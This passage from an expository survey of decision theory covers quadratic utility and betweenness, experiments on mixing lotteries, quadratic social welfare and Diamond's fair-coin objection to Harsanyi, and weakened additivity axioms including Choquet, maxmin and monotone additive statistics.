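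If at least one indifference surface is flat and we make no assumption about a person's attitude to mixtures, her preference can also have three layers. She may like mixtures of good lotteries, be neutral about mixtures of middling ones and dislike mixtures of bad ones. Her utility is quadratic in the top and bottom layers.

The division into parts is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a person ranks lotteries by a value that equals the average payoff μ when μ ≤ ½ and 4μ² − (4μ − 2)m − ½ when μ > ½, where m is the average squared payoff. The two formulas agree at μ = ½. A coin toss between ½ and 1 has a value of 1.125, and so does a 13/16 chance of 1. Their equal mixture has a value of about 1.133, so betweenness fails here, although it holds among all lotteries with an average of ½ or less.

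Quadratic utility also separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to mixing. A person is averse to risk, meaning they dislike a wider spread of payoffs with the same average, if φ is concave in each outcome. If their utility is the product of two expected utilities, they can be averse to risk and still prefer a mixture of two indifferent lotteries to either one. If it is the sum of one expected utility and the square of another, they can be averse to both risk and mixing. Under rank-dependent utility, a rival theory that reweights probabilities according to the order of the outcomes, a risk-averse person can never strictly prefer a mixture.

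Segal later weakened mixture symmetry in the same way as independence. For each pair of indifferent lotteries, he requires only one α strictly between 0 and ½, which may vary with the pair, for which the two mirror-image mixtures are equally good. His result covers continuous and monotone preferences that, along the line between any two indifferent lotteries, either rise to a single best mixture and then fall, or fall to a single worst one and then rise. Such a preference has a quadratic utility if and only if it satisfies the weakened axiom, and the decision maker then either likes mixtures everywhere or dislikes them everywhere. Segal's formal statement exempts lines that contain a third indifferent lottery, but with that exemption weighted utility would meet all the conditions without being quadratic. As with the weak form of independence, no finite set of choices can refute the weakened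 axiom.

### Spherical utility over lotteries

The spherical utility c‖p‖² + v·p is quadratic in probabilities, with φ(xᵢ, xⱼ) equal to ½(vᵢ + vⱼ), plus c when i = j. The term v·p is an expected utility. The squared length ‖p‖² is the chance that two independent draws from the lottery give the same outcome. This chance is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/n for an even spread over n outcomes. A person likes to spread probability over many outcomes if c is negative, and to concentrate it if c is positive.

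For example, let v = (1, 0.9, 0) for three holidays and let c = −0.2. The first holiday for certain has utility 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the second has utility 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A coin toss between them has utility 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the agent prefers the coin toss to the better holiday. This violates monotonicity, because the agent accepts a chance of a worse outcome only for the sake of variety. To avoid such violations, the entries of v for any two outcomes must differ by at least 2|c|, which is 0.4 here.

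Spherical preferences over lotteries satisfy orthogonal independence whenever all the shifted vectors are still lotteries, by the same algebra as before. The converse does not follow from Chambers and Echenique's theorem, which they prove for all of Rⁿ. The lotteries over n outcomes form only a simplex, a bounded piece of a flat surface. Every shift within it must have entries that sum to zero, and many of the shifts in the proof would make some probability negative.

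### Experiments on betweenness

Early experiments found many violations of betweenness but no consistent direction. Chew and colleagues report that Coombs and Huang found violations in 45 per cent of cases in 1976. Of these violations, 59 per cent favoured mixtures and 41 per cent went against them. In a 1986 experiment by Chew and William Waller, with 56 observations, the direction depended on the prizes.

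| Three possible prizes | Favoured mixtures | Went against mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 100 | 32% | 0% |
| −40, 0, 60 | 21% | 11% |
| −100, −40, 0 | 11% | 21% |

This resembles the preference with three layers, in which people like mixtures among good lotteries and dislike them among bad ones. But the sample was small, and random answers would have violated betweenness half the time, more often than the participants' answers did.

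Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, confirmed that violations of betweenness were widespread and ruled out intransitive preferences as their source. The violations were less systematic when the experimenters presented a mixture as a two-stage lottery instead of listing its final probabilities, which is further evidence that people do not treat the two descriptions as equivalent.

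McGranaghan and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 2,102 participants, in their 2026 study of the Allais effects. They asked how large a prize would have to be for a 90 per cent chance of winning it to be as good as $27 for certain. They also asked how large the prize would have to be for a one-in-ten chance of facing that gamble, and $27 otherwise, to be as good as $27 for certain. Betweenness requires the two answers to be equal. A lower second answer means the person finds the mixture more attractive than the gamble alone.

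The second answer was lower on average for most of the 20 combinations of probabilities. The gap was largest when both the chance of winning the gamble and the weight on the gamble were small. It was close to zero near the probabilities that Allais made famous, so experiments limited to those would have missed it. Noise is an unlikely explanation because participants gave valuations instead of choosing between lotteries. However, the experiment covered only mixtures of a sure payment with a gamble that has one prize. Individuals' answers also varied widely, and roughly half of that variation reflected real differences in preferences.

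The two older quadratic theories cannot explain these results. The first adds the square of one expected utility to another expected utility, which implies an aversion to mixtures everywhere. The second multiplies two expected utilities, which implies an attraction to mixtures everywhere and a fixed pattern of Allais effects that most of the data do not show. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore propose a new quadratic utility called upside potential. It is an expected utility plus the product of the total chance of winning something and an expected valuation of the winnings.

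In a simple version, the utility and the valuation of a prize both equal its size in dollars. Then $15 for certain has value 15 + 1 × 15 = 30, and a coin toss for $40 has value 20 + ½ × 20 = 30. An equal mixture of the two has an expected prize of $17.50 and a 75 per cent chance of winning, so its value is 17.5 + 0.75 × 17.5, or about 30.6. Mixtures that put a quarter or three quarters of the weight on the coin toss both have a value of about 30.5, in line with mixture symmetry.

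The new theory allows seven combinations of attitudes to the two Allais effects and to mixtures. After separating preferences from noise, McGranaghan and colleagues found that these seven accounted for 81 per cent of observations. They devised the theory to fit these data, so testing it requires new experiments. They suggest testing its prediction that, within any one triangle, someone who dislikes mixtures of a sure payment and a gamble also dislikes mixtures of lotteries with a greater chance of winning nothing.

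### Deliberate randomisation

People also mix lotteries by giving different answers to the same question. Adeney (2026) reviews experiments on this in *Motivating Mixtures*. In one by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, 71 per cent of participants changed their answer at least once when the same question was asked several times in a row, and 90 per cent did when the repetitions were spread out. In a later study with repeated questions, 52 per cent of participants always mixed their answers and 17 per cent never did.

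If people like mixtures, changing their answer when a question is repeated is not a mistake. When the experimenter pays for one of ten repeated questions at random, a person who wants a mixture with 70 per cent of one lottery can get it by choosing that lottery seven times. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, tested this connection by having people both choose mixtures directly and answer repeated questions. About 94 per cent of participants showed some preference for mixing, and those who mixed more in one task tended to mix more in the other. But Feldman and Rehbeck also point out that expected utility with a standard kind of random error makes the same predictions as a theory in which people value randomising, so varying answers can fit either explanation.

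Adeney's own experiment, with 900 participants, has two steps designed to distinguish between the explanations. First, a participant uses a slider to choose a mixture of two lotteries. Later, she chooses a mixture of her first mixture and one of the original lotteries. If she chose the first mixture because it was the best available, she should now put all the weight on it. If her weights merely reflected an uncertain sense of which lottery was better, she should again lean towards the lottery she favoured before.

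About half of the answers in the first step were true mixtures. In the main version of the experiment, only 15 per cent of the relevant pairs of answers fitted a strict preference for mixtures, even though Adeney counted a weight of 90 per cent as full weight. Random answers would have fitted it 18 per cent of the time. About 76 per cent of the pairs fitted noisy choice between the lotteries, compared with 60 per cent for random answers.

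The comparison favours noisy choice less than it appears to, because the test for noisy choice depends only on which side of one half the two weights fall, and so is much easier to pass. The comparison also assumes that people who like mixtures choose them without error, so someone who wanted her earlier mixture but moved the slider imprecisely would count as evidence against a taste for mixing. Still, if most people had such a taste, more than 15 per cent should have chosen the same mixture again. The average attraction to mixtures in the valuations of McGranaghan and colleagues is compatible with this result if it comes from a minority of people, or mainly from mixtures that include a guaranteed payment.

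A person may also randomise because she cannot rank the options. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) report experiments on choice under uncertainty in *Difficult Decisions*. Many choices that violated subjective expected utility also failed to fit flexible theories of complete preferences. They conclude that deliberate randomisation has three sources: indifference, a wish to hedge and incomplete preferences. Of these, only the wish to hedge is a taste for mixtures that quadratic utility can represent.

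One can also test for a taste for mixtures without assuming any formula. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) gives a test of whether observed choices fit some complete and transitive preference under which a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than both. For any finite menu, the test lists options that must be at least as good as the menu's worst member. The list includes all mixtures of the menu's members, anything the person has chosen over an option on the list, and any mixture of options on the list. If every member of the menu is strictly better than something on the list, none of them can be the worst, and the choices do not fit such a preference. If every finite menu passes, a suitable preference exists. The number of checks needed is at most the number of options that the person has strictly preferred to something, and researchers can also require the preference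 to respect monotonicity.

Attitudes to mixing matter in game theory because the standard concept of equilibrium may require players to randomise, which a player who dislikes mixtures would refuse to do. But the economist Jerry Green argued in 1987 that someone who likes mixtures can be led through a series of choices to a lottery that is worse than her first in every respect. Chew and colleagues reply that a person might accept this loss because she enjoys gambling. Under the preference with three layers, her losses are limited because her taste for randomising disappears once her prospects are bad enough.

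### Harsanyi's theorem and the fair coin

A society that chooses policies with uncertain effects also faces lotteries. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every individual and society as a whole maximise expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive.

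The proof relies on society's preferences satisfying independence. Because society is indifferent whenever all its members are, social utility can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities, (U₁, …, U_I). Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportions and, under independence, their social utilities too. A function that preserves mixtures is linear, apart from a constant, so social utility is a₁U₁ + … + a_IU_I for some weights a₁, …, a_I.

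Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, list three common objections. The weights have no fixed meaning, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, and doubling one person's utilities halves that person's weight. A sum also ignores how utility is distributed. And if people disagree about probabilities as well as what they want, the theorem's assumptions can leave a single person in charge of every decision.

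In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection, to independence itself. In his example, a government must give one indivisible good to either of two identical people, A and B, and is indifferent about which of them gets it. Independence implies that it must also be indifferent between giving the good to A outright and tossing a coin for it. Most people would say the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both a chance.

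Courts have taken this view of far graver choices. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because this was the fairest method and the only protection against partiality. The second reason doesn't depend on fairness, because a lottery leaves officials no room for prejudice or bribes.

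### Quadratic social welfare

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility for individuals but replace independence for society with two other conditions. The first, mixture symmetry, requires that if society is indifferent between p and q, it is also indifferent between mixtures of them that swap their probabilities, such as a 2/3 chance of p with a 1/3 chance of q and the reverse. Society's indifference between p and q is a judgement that the competing claims of those who prefer p and those who prefer q balance, and preferring one of these mixtures to the other would contradict that judgement. The second condition, randomisation preference, requires society to strictly prefer a fair coin toss between p and q to either one if it is indifferent between them but at least one person prefers p and another prefers q.

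They also assume that social preferences are continuous and that society prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody. All these conditions hold if and only if social welfare is a quadratic function of individual expected utilities,

W(u₁, …, u_I) = ΣᵢΣⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ,

that increases with each person's utility and is strictly quasi-concave. Strictly quasi-concave means that the midpoint of two different but equally good lists of utilities is better than either. The result follows from the theorem about lotteries. Since mixing lotteries mixes the lists of utilities, W inherits mixture symmetry, and randomisation preference rules out the part that would obey betweenness.

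For two people, one such function is W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂. Suppose each gets utility 1 from the good in Diamond's example and 0 without it. Giving the good to A produces utilities (1, 0), so W = 1. A fair coin toss gives each person an expected utility of ½, so W = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25. If A gets the good with probability α and B gets it with probability 1 − α, W is 1 + α(1−α), which is highest at α = ½ and about 1.22 at both 1/3 and 2/3. Harsanyi's unweighted sum, u₁ + u₂, is 1 in every case.

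Another quadratic function shows how such a society treats inequality. Suppose utilities are positive and we can compare them between people, including statements such as "A is twice as well off as B". If W must treat everyone alike and rank lists the same way when we rescale all utilities together, Epstein and Segal show that it can take the form

μ² − K × variance,

where μ is the average utility, the variance measures how widely utilities differ between people, and K is a positive number. As K approaches zero, only average utility matters, as in a utilitarian sum. With two people and K = 1, the formula is simply u₁u₂.

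Epstein and Segal acknowledge that any strictly quasi-concave welfare function expresses a concern for fair chances, so the case for a quadratic one rests on mixture symmetry. They reject a similar axiom for three equally good lotteries, p, q and r, under which swapping the weights on p and q would never change how good a mixture of the three is. If r were the same as q, that axiom would make every mixture of p and q exactly as good as p itself, so tossing a coin between them could have no value.

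Other ways of valuing a coin toss violate mixture symmetry. Kurata and Nakamura require only that a fair coin toss between two outcomes be at least as good as one of them. Together with other conditions, this gives a family of rules that scale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then take the lowest of several weighted sums. In the extreme case, a policy is as good as its expected utility for the person who does worst. That rule ranks utilities of (0.2, 1) and (0.9, 0.2) equally. A mixture with a quarter of the weight on the first gives (0.725, 0.4), while one with three quarters gives (0.375, 0.8). The rule ranks the first mixture higher, because its lowest entry is 0.4 rather than 0.375, but mixture symmetry requires the two to be ranked equally.

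### Tossing the coin again

One reply to Diamond is that his reasoning would keep the government from ever handing over the good. If the coin comes up in favour of A, the government still has one good and two identical people, so it should prefer to toss again, and the same is true after every later toss.

Epstein and Segal answer that the situation has changed, because B has already had a fair chance. A society that cares about the process should carry out the plan it made before the toss, and it can do so by updating its welfare function. With W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂, any later policy with utilities (u₁, u₂) would have been half of a lottery whose other half gave the good to B. The expected utilities of that lottery are ½u₁ for A and ½u₂ + ½ for B. Putting these into W, multiplying by four and dropping a constant gives

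W* = 3u₁ + 2u₂ + u₁u₂.

Giving the good to A now scores 3, and another toss scores 1.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.75, so the government keeps its word. B has less weight than A because B has already had a chance. The updated function is still quadratic, so the same axioms hold after the toss.

The drawback of quadratic social welfare is that what society should do now depends on what might have happened but did not. Expected utility avoids this because independence makes unrealised branches irrelevant. Epstein and Segal think respect for the process justifies this dependence in social choices, even if it would be questionable in an individual's choices.

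Harsanyi's other argument, from 1975, is that nature already distributes talents and health randomly at birth. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If random allocation has moral value, a government could apparently improve matters by using genetic engineering to reassign everyone's genes at random, which few people would support.

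Epstein and Segal accept that such a policy would be wrong, and say that their theory can explain why. If we count birth as the first toss, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, so a second lottery makes society worse off. A utilitarian would be indifferent to the second lottery. They make the same point about a future in which surgeons could exchange organs without risk or cost. When someone's kidney fails, a utilitarian would be indifferent between leaving that person with the loss and drawing lots to choose someone who must give up a healthy kidney in exchange.

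This answer depends on the date from which society counts lotteries. Suppose an army must conscript one of two people who are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue. If the law has always sent the green-eyed person, the assignment of eye colour was already a lottery, and another adds nothing. If society is indifferent about which of them to send, it should toss a coin. Epstein and Segal's axioms do not determine which description is right, because they fix neither the starting date nor each person's weight on that date.

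## Additivity restricted to some uncertain payoffs

By de Finetti's theorem, a person whose preferences satisfy full additivity and monotonicity ranks acts by expected value, and so cannot be averse to risk or to unknown odds. Weaker axioms can allow such aversion because they require the ranking of two acts to stay the same for only some choices of an act z added to both. As before, preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.

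### Orthogonal additions

With three or more states, orthogonal independence and monotonicity also lead to expected value. Chambers and Echenique interpret orthogonal independence for acts x, y and z that have no negative payoffs. For such acts, z is orthogonal to x and y exactly when it pays nothing in any state where x or y pays something. They infer that z hedges the risks of x and y equally well.

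This interpretation covers only a small part of the axiom. When all three vectors are non-negative, z changes only payoffs that the two options share, so the axiom reduces to the sure-thing principle, which risk-averse people can satisfy. Risk neutrality follows only from the cases with negative payoffs.

Suppose a person has $4 whatever the weather, thinks rain, cloud and sun equally likely, and maximises the expected logarithm of her money. She prefers whichever act gives the higher product of final amounts. She refuses the bet y = (3, −2, 0), because betting would leave her with (7, 2, 4), whose product is 56, and not betting leaves her with (4, 4, 4), whose product is 64. The act z = (20, 30, 0) is orthogonal to y, since 60 − 60 = 0, and also to the zero vector, which represents not betting. If she also has z, she ends up with (24, 34, 4) without the bet and (27, 32, 4) with it. The products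 are 3,264 and 3,456, so she now accepts the bet.

Her change of mind is reasonable. She is richer, and z partly hedges the bet because it pays more in the state where the bet loses than in the state where it wins. If she doesn't bet, there is no risk for z to hedge.

### Ellsberg's urn

The hedging interpretation can fail even for non-negative acts if the odds are unknown. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet below pays $90 if it wins.

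| Bet | Payoffs on red, black, yellow | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (90, 0, 0) | 30 |
| Black | (0, 90, 0) | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | (90, 0, 90) | 30 to 90 |
| Black or yellow | (0, 90, 90) | 60 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow, because they prefer known odds. These choices violate full additivity, since adding z = (0, 0, 90) to the first two bets gives the other two. They also violate orthogonal independence, because z is orthogonal to both of the first two. No probabilities make both choices maximise expected value, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse.

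A bet on yellow hedges a bet on black much better than it hedges a bet on red. Adding yellow to black makes the number of winning balls certain, whereas adding it to red makes a previously certain number uncertain.

*Revealed Invariant Preference* describes the same conflict in terms of a likelihood ranking of events. In such a ranking, called a qualitative probability, adding the same disjoint event to two others never changes their order. De Finetti conjectured that every qualitative probability comes from numerical probabilities. In 1959, Kraft and co-authors disproved this with a ranking of events built from five states, which includes these comparisons:

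- States 3 and 5 together are less likely than state 2.
- States 2 and 3 are less likely than states 1 and 5.
- States 2 and 5 are less likely than states 3 and 4.
- States 1 and 4 are less likely than states 2, 3 and 5.

Each state appears equally often on the two sides of the list, so if the states had probabilities, both sides would have the same total. But the left total would also have to be smaller, because each left-hand side would be less than its right-hand side. So additivity for disjoint bets is too weak to guarantee that the states have probabilities, even though Ellsberg's choices violate it.

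### Payoffs that rise and fall together

In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), the economist David Schmeidler proposed a theory that allows Ellsberg's choices. Two acts are comonotonic if no change of state raises the payoff of one and lowers the payoff of the other. Comonotonic acts therefore cannot hedge each other. The bets on red and on yellow are not comonotonic, because a change from red to yellow lowers the payoff of the first bet and raises that of the second.

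Schmeidler's comonotonic independence axiom applies to mixtures. For money payoffs, it is equivalent to requiring that, whenever x, y and z are pairwise comonotonic, x ≽ y if and only if x + z ≽ y + z. In the urn example, z is not comonotonic with red or with black, so the axiom does not apply.

If a person satisfies this axiom and monotonicity, and is not indifferent among all acts, she has a unique capacity ν. A capacity gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one, and never gives a larger event less weight than a smaller one it contains. Unlike probabilities, the weights of disjoint events need not add up. She ranks acts by their Choquet expectation. If the payoffs in increasing order are x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, and Aᵢ contains the states in positions i to n of that order, the Choquet expectation is

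x₍₁₎ + (x₍₂₎ − x₍₁₎)ν(A₂) + … + (x₍ₙ₎ − x₍ₙ₋₁₎)ν(Aₙ).

The person is sure of the lowest payoff, and the formula weights each further increase by the capacity of the event in which she receives it.

For the urn, suppose ν is 1/3 for red, 1/6 each for black and yellow, 2/3 for black or yellow, and 1/2 each for red or black and red or yellow. The bets on red and black are then worth $30 and $15, and the bets on red or yellow and black or yellow are worth $45 and $60. This person therefore makes Ellsberg's choices, preferring red to black and black or yellow to red or yellow.

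Comonotonic additions do preserve her ranking. For example, she is indifferent between (90, 0, 0) and (60, 60, 0), which are both worth $30. Adding (30, 30, 0) to each gives (120, 30, 0), worth 30 × 1/2 + 90 × 1/3 = $45, and (90, 90, 0), worth 90 × 1/2 = $45.

Acts that rank the states in the same order are comonotonic, so within each order the half-space proof gives linear utility. The weights can change from one order to another. In this example, red always has weight 1/3, whichever of black and yellow pays more has weight 1/6, and the other has weight 1/2. If a bet fits more than one order, its value must be the same in each. A bet on red or black fits both the order red, black, yellow and the order black, red, yellow, so red and black must have the same total weight in both. A single capacity is therefore enough to determine the weights for every order.

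In the original versions of this theory and the worst-case theory below, the prizes of acts are lotteries. One can then measure payoffs in expected utility, so a person may be averse to risk even when she knows the odds. The versions with money payoffs assume she is neutral to known risks.

Principi and colleagues studied the opposite restriction, in which x and z are anticomonotonic, meaning that they never both rise from one state to another. This restriction forces full additivity, although they had expected it to give another way to derive Choquet expectations. To see why, let I(x) be the sure amount that is as good as x, and suppose that I(x + z) = I(x) + I(z) whenever x and z are anticomonotonic.

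- Since x and −x are anticomonotonic, I(−x) = −I(x).
- If x and y are comonotonic, x + y and −y are anticomonotonic. Hence I(x) = I(x + y) − I(y), so I is also additive over comonotonic acts.
- Any act is the sum of one that rises from state to state and one that falls. For example, (1, 3, 2) = (0, 2, 2) + (1, 1, 0). For two arbitrary acts, we can group the rising parts together and the falling parts together. I is additive within each group and between the groups, and so over the two acts.

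With monotonicity, the functional I must be an expected value. Additivity for hedges is therefore as strong as additivity for all acts. The person in the urn example violates additivity for hedges because she values black and yellow at $15 each but the two together at $60.

### Constant additions and the worst case

A constant act pays the same in every state, so it is comonotonic with every act and hedges none. Many rankings meet the requirement that adding the same constant to two acts leaves their order unchanged. If the probabilities are known, for example, a person could rank acts by their median payoff, as Mu, Pomatto and colleagues note in *Monotone Additive Statistics* (2021).

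In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler combined a slightly stronger axiom, certainty independence, with an aversion to unknown odds. Certainty independence requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with the same constant act. For money payoffs, this means that the ranking doesn't change if we add a constant to both acts or multiply both by the same positive number. Their other main axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if x ~ y, any mixture αx + (1−α)y is at least as good as x. Together with monotonicity, these axioms hold if and only if an act's value is its lowest expected value over some closed convex set C of probabilities.

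The proof uses constants to compare acts that are not equally good. Let I(x) again be the sure amount as good as x. If I(x) = I(y), uncertainty aversion implies that ½x + ½y is worth at least I(x), and doubling gives I(x + y) ≥ I(x) + I(y). If y is worse than x, we can add a constant to y to make them equally good, apply the same inequality and subtract the constant from both sides. For every act, a separating plane gives a linear function that equals I at that act and is nowhere below I. Monotonicity makes the function's weights non-negative, and additivity for constants makes them sum to one, so they are probabilities. C is the set of these probabilities.

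For the urn, let C contain all probabilities that give red 1/3 and black between 1/6 and 1/2, or 15 to 45 black balls. In the worst case, a bet on black wins on only 15 balls, while a bet on black or yellow always wins on 60. The four bets have the same values as in the Choquet example, so this person also makes Ellsberg's choices. Adding a sure $10 to any bet raises its value by $10. She can rule out some compositions of the urn. If she treated them all as possible, a bet on black would be worth nothing to her.

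Each theory allows preferences that the other excludes. Suppose one forecaster gives rain, cloud and sun probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, and another gives them 50, 10 and 40 per cent. A person values each act by its expected payoff under the less favourable forecast. A ticket that pays $10 in sun is worth $2 to her, under the first forecast, and one that pays $10 in cloud or sun is worth $5, under the second. Together they pay nothing in rain, $10 in cloud and $20 in sun, which is worth $9 under either forecast. The tickets are comonotonic, but the pair is worth $2 more than the two tickets valued separately, so her preference has no Choquet form. Conversely, a capacity can represent someone who likes unknown odds, which uncertainty aversion excludes. A Choquet preference that satisfies uncertainty aversion belongs to both theories, and its set C contains all probabilities that give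 each event at least its capacity.

Experiments also raise doubts about constant additions. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, cites an experiment by Baillon and Placido that rejected constant aversion to unknown odds and found substantial evidence that this aversion falls as people become better off. Other experiments found violations of certainty independence.

Ozbek therefore lets the capacity depend on how well off the person is, measured by the sure amount she finds as good as the act. Suppose she is indifferent between keeping v for certain and an act that pays v + a if event A occurs and v − b otherwise. Her capacity for A at that level is b/(a + b). If she has $100 and is indifferent between keeping it and taking a bet that wins $50 on black and loses $10 otherwise, her capacity for black is 10/60, or 1/6. If at $1,000 she would be indifferent to a bet that wins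 $60 on black and loses $20 otherwise, her capacity for black at that level is 1/4. Within this theory, adding a constant c to every payoff of an act always raises its value by c if and only if the capacity is the same at all levels. The theory does not determine whether a change in capacity reflects different beliefs about the urn or a different attitude to not knowing.

### Uncorrelated additions

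Suppose there are n equally likely states and every act's payoff has mean zero. Chambers and Echenique suggest interpreting a ranking of such acts as a measure of riskiness or dispersion. The covariance of x and z is x·z/n, so two acts are orthogonal exactly when they are uncorrelated. Orthogonal independence then requires that adding any z uncorrelated with both x and y leave their ranking unchanged.

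Mean-zero acts on n states form a space of n − 1 dimensions, so the sphere theorem applies when n ≥ 4. The preference then has a utility of the form c‖x‖² + v·x. Since the mean is zero, ‖x‖² is n times the variance. The term v·x lets the person care which states bring gains and losses. A farmer might dislike a loss in a drought more than the same loss in a wet year.

Suppose instead that every act is as good as any rearrangement of its payoffs across states. Then (1, −1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 0) must have the same utility, so v₁ − v₂ = v₂ − v₁ and hence v₁ = v₂. Likewise, all the entries of v are equal. Since the payoffs sum to zero, v·x is then zero for every act. Only three preferences remain: lower variance is better, higher variance is better, or all mean-zero acts are equally good.

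For example, x = (2, −2, 0, 0) has variance 2 and y = (1, 1, −1, −1) has variance 1. Adding z = (0, 0, 3, −3), which is uncorrelated with both, raises each variance by 4.5 and preserves the ranking. The result also means that only the variance of a risk matters. The acts (3, −1, −1, −1) and (−3, 1, 1, 1) both have variance 3, so a person must be indifferent between a small chance of a large gain and a small chance of a large loss.

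Suppose we allow payoffs with any mean and require values, not just rankings, to be additive over uncorrelated acts. If a sure amount is worth itself and relabelling never matters, the value of an act is its mean plus a multiple of its variance. Monotonicity then makes the multiple zero. For example, a free ticket that pays $100 in one of four equally likely states has mean 25 and variance 1,875. If someone subtracted a tenth of the variance from the mean, they would value the ticket at −162.5, although it can never lose money. Someone who added a tenth of the variance would pay to accept a one-in-four chance of losing $100. As Mu and colleagues point out, only the expectation is both monotone and additive for uncorrelated payoffs on finitely many states.

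### Independent additions

Two payoffs are statistically independent if learning one gives no information about the other. Independent payoffs with finite variance are uncorrelated, but some dependent payoffs are uncorrelated too. Independence is therefore a stricter condition on z than zero correlation. An axiom that covers only independent additions applies to fewer cases, so it is weaker and more preferences satisfy it.

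Suppose a person values a risk X at

K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[exp(aX)],

where E is the expectation and a is a nonzero number. This is the sure amount as good as X for someone who maximises expected utility and whose aversion to a given bet does not depend on her wealth. She is averse to risk if a is negative and seeks it if a is positive. If X and Z are independent, E[exp(a(X + Z))] is the product of E[exp(aX)] and E[exp(aZ)], and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Hence K_a(X + Z) = K_a(X) + K_a(Z).

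Additivity can fail for uncorrelated risks. On four equally likely states, let x = (100, −100, 0, 0) and z = (0, 0, 100, −100). They are uncorrelated but dependent, because z pays nothing whenever x wins or loses. If a is −0.01, each risk alone is as bad as losing about $24.02, but together they are as bad as losing $43.38. Two independent risks with the same distributions would be as bad as losing $48.05, because both could lose at once.

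Independence can be very rare when there are few states. With five equally likely states, a non-constant act is independent only of constants. If two events contain i and j states, independence requires their joint probability to be ij/25. This probability must also be a multiple of 1/5, which is possible only if i or j is 0 or 5. Mu and colleagues therefore assume a richer set of states, in which every risk has independent copies.

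They call a value a monotone additive statistic if it depends only on a risk's distribution, equals the payoff when the payoff is constant, is monotone, and is additive over independent risks. For bounded risks, they prove that every such statistic is a weighted average of K_a over different values of a. The average can include the expectation (the limit as a approaches zero), the highest possible payoff (the limit as a goes to plus infinity) and the lowest possible payoff (the limit as a goes to minus infinity).

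Preferences lead to the same values. Suppose a continuous and monotone ranking survives the addition of any constant and of any independent risk with mean zero. Let Φ(X) be the sure amount as good as X. For independent X and Y, replacing X by Φ(X) and then Y by Φ(Y) gives

X + Y ~ Φ(X) + Y ~ Φ(X) + Φ(Y),

so Φ is additive.

An average of several K_a can combine attitudes that expected utility with a single a cannot. With equal weights on a = 0.01 and a = −0.01, a person would pay about $1.17 for a 1 per cent chance of winning $100, which is more than the expected win of $1. She would pay the same amount to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing $100. A preference represented by such an average violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom unless all the weight is on one value of a.

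Mu and colleagues apply the same result to random waiting times for a reward, where adding an independent delay to both options should not change their ranking. They cite an experiment by DeJarnette and co-authors in which 84.7 per cent of participants were sometimes averse to uncertain waiting times and sometimes attracted to them. Averages of K_a allow both attitudes, whereas standard discounted utility implies that people always like uncertain waiting times.

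One argument for these preferences concerns large organisations in which many people choose among independent risks without consulting each other. If they all use the same monotone additive statistic, no other available combination of choices stochastically dominates theirs, meaning that none has a higher chance of exceeding every total. Mu and colleagues prove that no other preferences guarantee this.

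The axiom still applies when a constant is added, so a person's attitude to a $10 bet cannot depend on her wealth. Mu and colleagues also consider a ranking that must stay the same only when the added payoff is independent and has mean zero. If the person is averse to risk, and large enough mean-zero risks are arbitrarily bad for her, the value of X is v(E[X]) plus an average of K_a over negative values of a, where v is continuous and never decreases. The function v allows the weight she puts on average payoff to change as the average rises.

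We get variance again if we change the companion axiom and the set of risks. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, studies measures of risk that are additive over independent risks and never fall when a risk spreads out around the same mean. On the set of all mean-zero risks with finite variance, every such measure is a non-negative multiple of the variance. The values K_a are not other examples, because E[exp(aX)] is infinite for some thick-tailed risks with finite variance. If the set also includes enough risks with infinite variance, the only such measure is the one that is always zero.

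The proof first considers bounded risks. If X has a smaller variance than Y, there is an independent background risk Z for which Y + Z is a more spread-out version of X + Z. The measure R therefore satisfies R(X) + R(Z) ≤ R(Y) + R(Z), so R(X) ≤ R(Y). If X and Y have the same variance but R(X) is larger, we can compare the sum of n independent copies of X with the sum of n independent copies of Y plus one further independent risk W. The second sum has the larger variance, so nR(X) ≤ nR(Y) + R(W), which is impossible when n is large. R therefore depends only on the variance, and since variances of independent risks add up, R must be proportional to it. Whitmeyer extends the result to unbounded risks by approximating them with bounded ones and showing that their tails cannot contribute anything extra.

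### The restrictions side by side

| Common addition z | Companion assumptions | Value of an act |
|---|---|---|
| Any act | Monotonicity | Expected value |
| Orthogonal to both changes | Monotonicity and at least three states | Expected value |
| Comonotonic with both acts | Monotonicity | Choquet expectation |
| Anticomonotonic | Monotonicity and a sure equivalent for every act | Expected value |
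| Constant | Monotonicity, invariance to scale and uncertainty aversion | Lowest expected value over a set of probabilities |
| Uncorrelated with both acts | Mean-zero payoffs, at least four equally likely states, and relabelling never matters | A positive, negative or zero multiple of the variance |
| Independent of both acts | Monotonicity, known probabilities and bounded payoffs | Average of (1/a) log E[exp(aX)] over values of a |

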